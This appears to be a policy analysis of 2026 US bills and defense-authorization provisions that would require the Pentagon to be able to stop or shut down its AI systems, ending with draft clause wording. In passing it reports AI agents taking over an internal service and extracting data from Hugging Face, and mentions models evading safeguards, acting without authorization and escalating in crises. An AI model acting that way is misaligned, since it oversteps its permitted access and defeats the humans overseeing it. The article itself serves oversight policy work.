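Committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could still pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If it doesn't, the bill expires on 3 January 2027 and he has to reintroduce it. If the bill became law on that last day, CISA's rules on the off switch would be due on 3 April.

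House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and their party will control the House in January, which will strengthen his position. On 1 December he said he expected more hearings and votes on AI, and that he would publish a separate bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He told the industry and the administration, "You're gonna get regulated." But any bill also needs to pass the Senate and be signed by President Trump, who dismissed the need for new guardrails in September.

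## Defense bills on military AI in 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act would bind companies. Congress would most likely use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, to require the Pentagon to be able to switch off its own AI. Few AI bills get a floor vote, but the NDAA nearly always becomes law. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the fiscal 2027 NDAA as the 66th annual act. Six of the acts since fiscal 1977 became law after a presidential veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

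LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the NDAA for fiscal 2026 already set up a steering committee on advanced AI, made up of senior Pentagon officials, and required a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses.

### How a provision gets into the act

A proposal is safest in the base text, the draft that the leaders of an armed services committee put before their members. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told NOTUS that a controversial proposal would not have made it in, because inclusion in the base text means the parties agree (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). Members can also propose amendments in committee and later on the floor. In July the House allowed 320 floor amendments to its version of the defense bill.

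The two chambers then negotiate a single text, both vote on it, and the president signs it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber wants, without a public vote.

### Slotkin's three bans

Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, soon after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, for mass surveillance inside the United States, or in lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The last two bans resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. The summary from the Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act*, otherwise urges the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

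The summary does not mention any requirement that the Pentagon be able to deactivate its AI, a time limit for doing so, or a report to Congress. The three bans would limit which systems the Pentagon may use, but would not ensure that anyone could stop a permitted system. For example, an AI agent that sent ammunition to the wrong port would not violate any of the bans.

### Gillibrand's bill on high-consequence uses

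A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, came closer to Luna's demand. Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June, three months before Luna made the demand. It covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include support for decisions about lethal targets, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own networks, autonomous weapons and any other use that the secretary considers dangerous enough. The bill would cover Maven, which helps commanders choose targets, but mostly not the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

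Before such a system goes into operation, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon has met a list of conditions. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating, overriding or terminating the system's functions, and the Pentagon must define when to use them. It must also have fallback procedures to continue the mission if the system fails. The Pentagon would therefore have to decide before an emergency when to stop a system and how to continue the work, which Luna's quoted remarks leave open.

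The bill also requires each such system to have an accountable person, or a chain of them, with the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" its use. A commander who is allowed to order a stop but has to wait for a cloud company's engineer to carry it out lacks that practical ability.

The bill sets no time limit for shutting down an AI system. It requires realistic tests of performance, reliability and resilience before deployment, but no specific test of how long a shutdown takes. The phrase "as appropriate to the application" would also let officials decide how much of each list applies. An approving official could accept a well-written shutdown procedure that takes six hours.

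The Pentagon would give Congress 15 days' notice before first deploying a new category of high-consequence AI, or notify it within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would describe the fallback procedures and identify the accountable people, so lawmakers would know whom to ask about a shutdown.

#### Deadlines of three and seven days

Gillibrand's bill would also use a new contract clause to set reporting deadlines for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, attempted espionage, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behavior by a model, such as acting on its own without authorization. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify Congress, so lawmakers might learn of a problem 10 or 14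 days after the company did.

In the July break-in, a report filed within those deadlines could have warned the Pentagon to check its own agents, but it could still have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI found between 5 and 7 July that its agents had taken over an internal service. If the company had recognized this as reportable behavior, its report would have been due between 12 and 14 July, after the agents obtained their first data from Hugging Face on 11 July. The clause requires the supplier to describe what it has done to contain the incident, but not to be able to stop the model.

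#### Autonomous weapons

The bill's strictest restriction is a general ban on autonomous weapons. Its exceptions include the supervised defenses of bases, ships and vehicles that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review, as long as operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

For any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its radio link would need such a resolution. The bill limits Senate debate to ten hours, but Congress and the president would still have to approve each weapon or category of weapons.

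Gillibrand announced the bill without cosponsors. Her office told Defense One that she would offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA (*New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*).

### Kelly's and Schiff's rules for weapons

Two more Democratic senators introduced bills in the following week. Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026 with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The bill would require mechanisms that let commanders or operators intervene in or stop a weapon's use of force.

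But Kelly's bill imposes this duty only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design." Under the second phrase, a company could build a drone without a radio link and then argue that remote termination isn't appropriate for that design. The bill also calls for fail-safes that enable manual control when an enemy jams the system. That could work for a gun with a crew beside it, but a jammed drone can't receive manual commands by radio.

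The bill would require the director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent testing office, to certify any weapon that can attack without human supervision before the military fields it. Testers would first try to deceive and jam the weapon, and would test it again after any significant software update. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets by hand, so they could continue with other equipment when the autonomous system was unavailable. Congress would receive reports and briefings twice a year.

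Kelly also wanted a central record of incidents, modeled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. It would include cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but nobody fired. If a Patriot crew in 2003 had reported a false track that it ignored, the report could have warned of the interference that probably helped to kill Nathan White.

Adam Schiff of California proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. It has the broadest shutdown provision for weapons, requiring that trained operators have clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions." The bill also defines an accountable officer as the highest-ranking one in the chain of command over the weapon. This may be a general hundreds of miles away, so the operators' own controls would matter far more in an emergency.

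Schiff's bill would also restore and widen the rule on lost contact that the Pentagon dropped from Directive 3000.09 in 2023. An uncrewed weapon that lost communications could attack only targets that an authorized person had already selected. That person could select one formation of enemy tanks or a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. The rule would protect a friendly column that drove into the area later if the person had selected one formation and the drone could tell the two apart, but not if the person had selected a type and the column had similar tanks. In either case, the rule would still allow the attack on the selected targets. The bill also sets no time limit for carrying out a stop order.

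### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the NDAA on 10 June. Its AI rules come mainly from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and include large parts of Kelly's bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text.

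Under these rules, the Pentagon would have to ensure that human operators can supervise the systems and that each system has a way to intervene or shut it down. The systems would also need fail-safes for manual control and records of how they selected targets. The committee would create a central record of failures and near misses and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Ted Lieu had sought a similar nuclear ban in 2023. But the committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

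This would create a legal duty to build a way of stopping weapons, but not to stop them immediately, since the Arms Control Association's account mentions no deadline. If Kelly's qualifications were included with his provisions, a weapon's designers would have considerable influence over whether the duty applied to it.

The committee would also write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a future secretary could not simply abolish it. The same independent office that Kelly chose would do the testing, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With less money to examine a fast-growing number of drones, the office could easily become a bottleneck or a formality. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), the bill would also give some testing authority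 to the new drone command, which might help.

Other parts of the committee's bill concern things that a shutdown depends on, judging by their titles in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One would add alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and another calls for an assessment of how AI affects troops' skills. Both affect what the Pentagon could fall back on after a shutdown. A third deals with a "functional bill of materials" for AI, normally a list of a system's components. If the Pentagon had to keep such lists, administrators could more quickly identify programs that relied on a faulty model. The bill would also set security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents.

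### The House version

The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. It isn't clear whether that version contains anything comparable to the Senate committee's rules. LawAI reports that the fiscal 2027 drafts include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, AI purchasing and adversaries' AI capabilities, but it doesn't say which chamber's draft contains which provisions. There is no publicly known requirement in the House bill that the Pentagon be able to deactivate its AI. If the bill has none, the Senate's negotiators will have to persuade the House to accept theirs.

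### The October bill on suppliers

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, joined Gillibrand in October on the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without instruction. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. The bill repeats the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines for reporting incidents.

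The proposal's requirements, as Vincent describes them, do not include a way to stop a model, but they would help the Pentagon decide which models to trust with passwords and permissions. That would limit how much AI activity it might need to stop. The proposal has a good chance of becoming law because it has a Republican sponsor and the committee's NDAA already contains a section with almost the same title.

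The proposals compare as follows on stopping an AI system.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Duty to be able to stop a system | Time limit | Main test or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, March | Pentagon | None in the summary | None | None in the summary |
| Gillibrand, June | Pentagon; suppliers must report incidents | Yes, for high-consequence uses | None in minutes or hours | Tests and senior approval; 15 days' notice to Congress |
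| Kelly, June | Pentagon | Yes, where practicable and suited to the design | None | Independent certification; reports twice a year |
| Schiff, June | Pentagon | Yes, for all functions of a weapon | None | Tests and senior review |
| Senate committee's NDAA, June | Pentagon | Yes, by intervention or termination | None reported | Independent testing; record of incidents |
| House NDAA, July | Pentagon | None reported | None reported | None reported |
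| Banks and Gillibrand, October | Large AI suppliers | None reported | None reported | Certification every 90 days; incident reports |

### Whether the Pentagon needs a law

The Pentagon usually answers that it already works within such limits. In June, an official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Becca Wasser, who leads defense research at Bloomberg Economics, told Defense One that Gillibrand's bill in many respects codifies long-standing norms, but might also check the Pentagon's full embrace of AI.

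If the Pentagon does keep to these norms, a law should require it to change little. The law would make the norms more permanent, because a secretary can rewrite a directive, as the June memorandum ordered Hegseth to do, but only Congress can change a statute. In October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to put robust guardrails into this year's NDAA, so that the Pentagon would protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations while developing military AI. The center is a liberal think tank, but the Republicans who accepted the committee's base text had already agreed to some of what it proposed.

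The administration's main objection is that rules cause delays that the country can't accept while competing with China. In his order of 2 June, Trump called for AI to be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats" and warned against burdensome regulation. Hegseth had said in January that the Pentagon would judge models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications." Defense officials also argue that AI must speed up American commanders' decisions, because opponents will speed up theirs.

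This objection has some force against Gillibrand's approval process. The Pentagon has only a handful of officials senior enough to sign, and if every major update needed a new signature, approvals could fall months behind the models. Requiring an act of Congress for a new kind of drone would be slower still. But the objection is much weaker against an off switch, because being able to stop a system doesn't force an operator to use it more slowly. An off switch would mainly require some engineering and a few days of exercises.

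Time pressure can even be a reason to want the shutoff switch. Vincent cites research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly when time is short. A commander relying on such a model in a crisis would need a way to stop using it quickly.

Some people in the administration are also cautious about military AI. Vice President JD Vance asked Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision-makers in war. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that troops must be very careful with AI and need confidence that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

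### Where the NDAA stood in December

The fiscal 2027 NDAA does not appear to have become law by 5 December. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the committee's version because of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote to proceed was 50 to 46, short of the 60 normally needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a new motion to take up the bill on 27 July, but there is no sign that the Senate has passed it since.

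In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate bill by its number. In a November 30 memo, the Pentagon was planning for the possibility that Congress would not authorize the new drone command.

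It is therefore too early to know which AI provisions will survive. On average, Congress has enacted these laws 45 days into the fiscal year, and by 5 December this one was at least 20 days behind that average. The disputes are about the war and an unrelated voter eligibility bill that the House attached, not about AI. Senate Democrats are unlikely to accept the voter eligibility bill.

The AI rules could still become law despite the delay in the Senate. In some recent years, including for fiscal 2025, the Senate didn't pass its own version, and leaders negotiated the final act from the committee's text instead. But they have to finish before this Congress ends on 3 January.

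Luna does not appear to have offered or backed any of these provisions. The House finished its bill 52 days before her Fox News interview, so by then she could no longer amend it on the floor. She could still ask the negotiators to add an off switch, but there is no public evidence that she has.

### Wording that would meet Luna's demand

None of the known provisions fully meets Luna's demand, because none requires an immediate stop. A clause requiring one might read as follows, organized by the four questions.

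1. Who may order the stop: "For each AI system in operational use, the secretary shall designate an officer, on duty at all hours, who may order a stop without the supplier's consent."

2. What exactly stops: "The order shall end the system's answers and actions, including those of any program it has started, and withdraw its permissions. For a weapon, the order shall end attacks and prevent new ones, or return the decision to fire to a person."

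3. How long it takes: "The secretary shall set a maximum time for each system, from the order to the system's last action. If an order cannot reach a weapon, the weapon shall stop at limits of time and area that its commander set before launch."

4. What does the work afterwards: "Each unit shall maintain a fallback and shall have worked with it for at least one full day in the past year."

The clause would also need a test, such as a yearly exercise in which the Pentagon stops each system and reports to the armed services committees how long each took to stop. The report could be classified, because knowing how long an air-defense battery takes to change modes would help an enemy. Congress could withhold money until the Pentagon delivers the report. The Senate committee's NDAA already does this for an overdue missile strategy, by withholding 15% of the travel budget of the Air Force secretary's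 office until the committees receive it.

The third item is the hardest to write. Fixed limits in the law, such as 30 seconds for an agent's permissions or an hour for an office chatbot, would soon be out of date, and no single limit suits every weapon. But if the secretary sets the limits, they could be too lenient. Reporting the measured times would let Congress object to a stop that takes all day.

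With only weeks left, negotiators would find it easier to amend the Senate committee's rule on intervention and termination than to agree on a new section. They could add "within a time that the secretary sets for each system and tests every year." But if the committee's rule covers only the use of force, the bill would still not require an off switch for AI agents that move supplies and change records.
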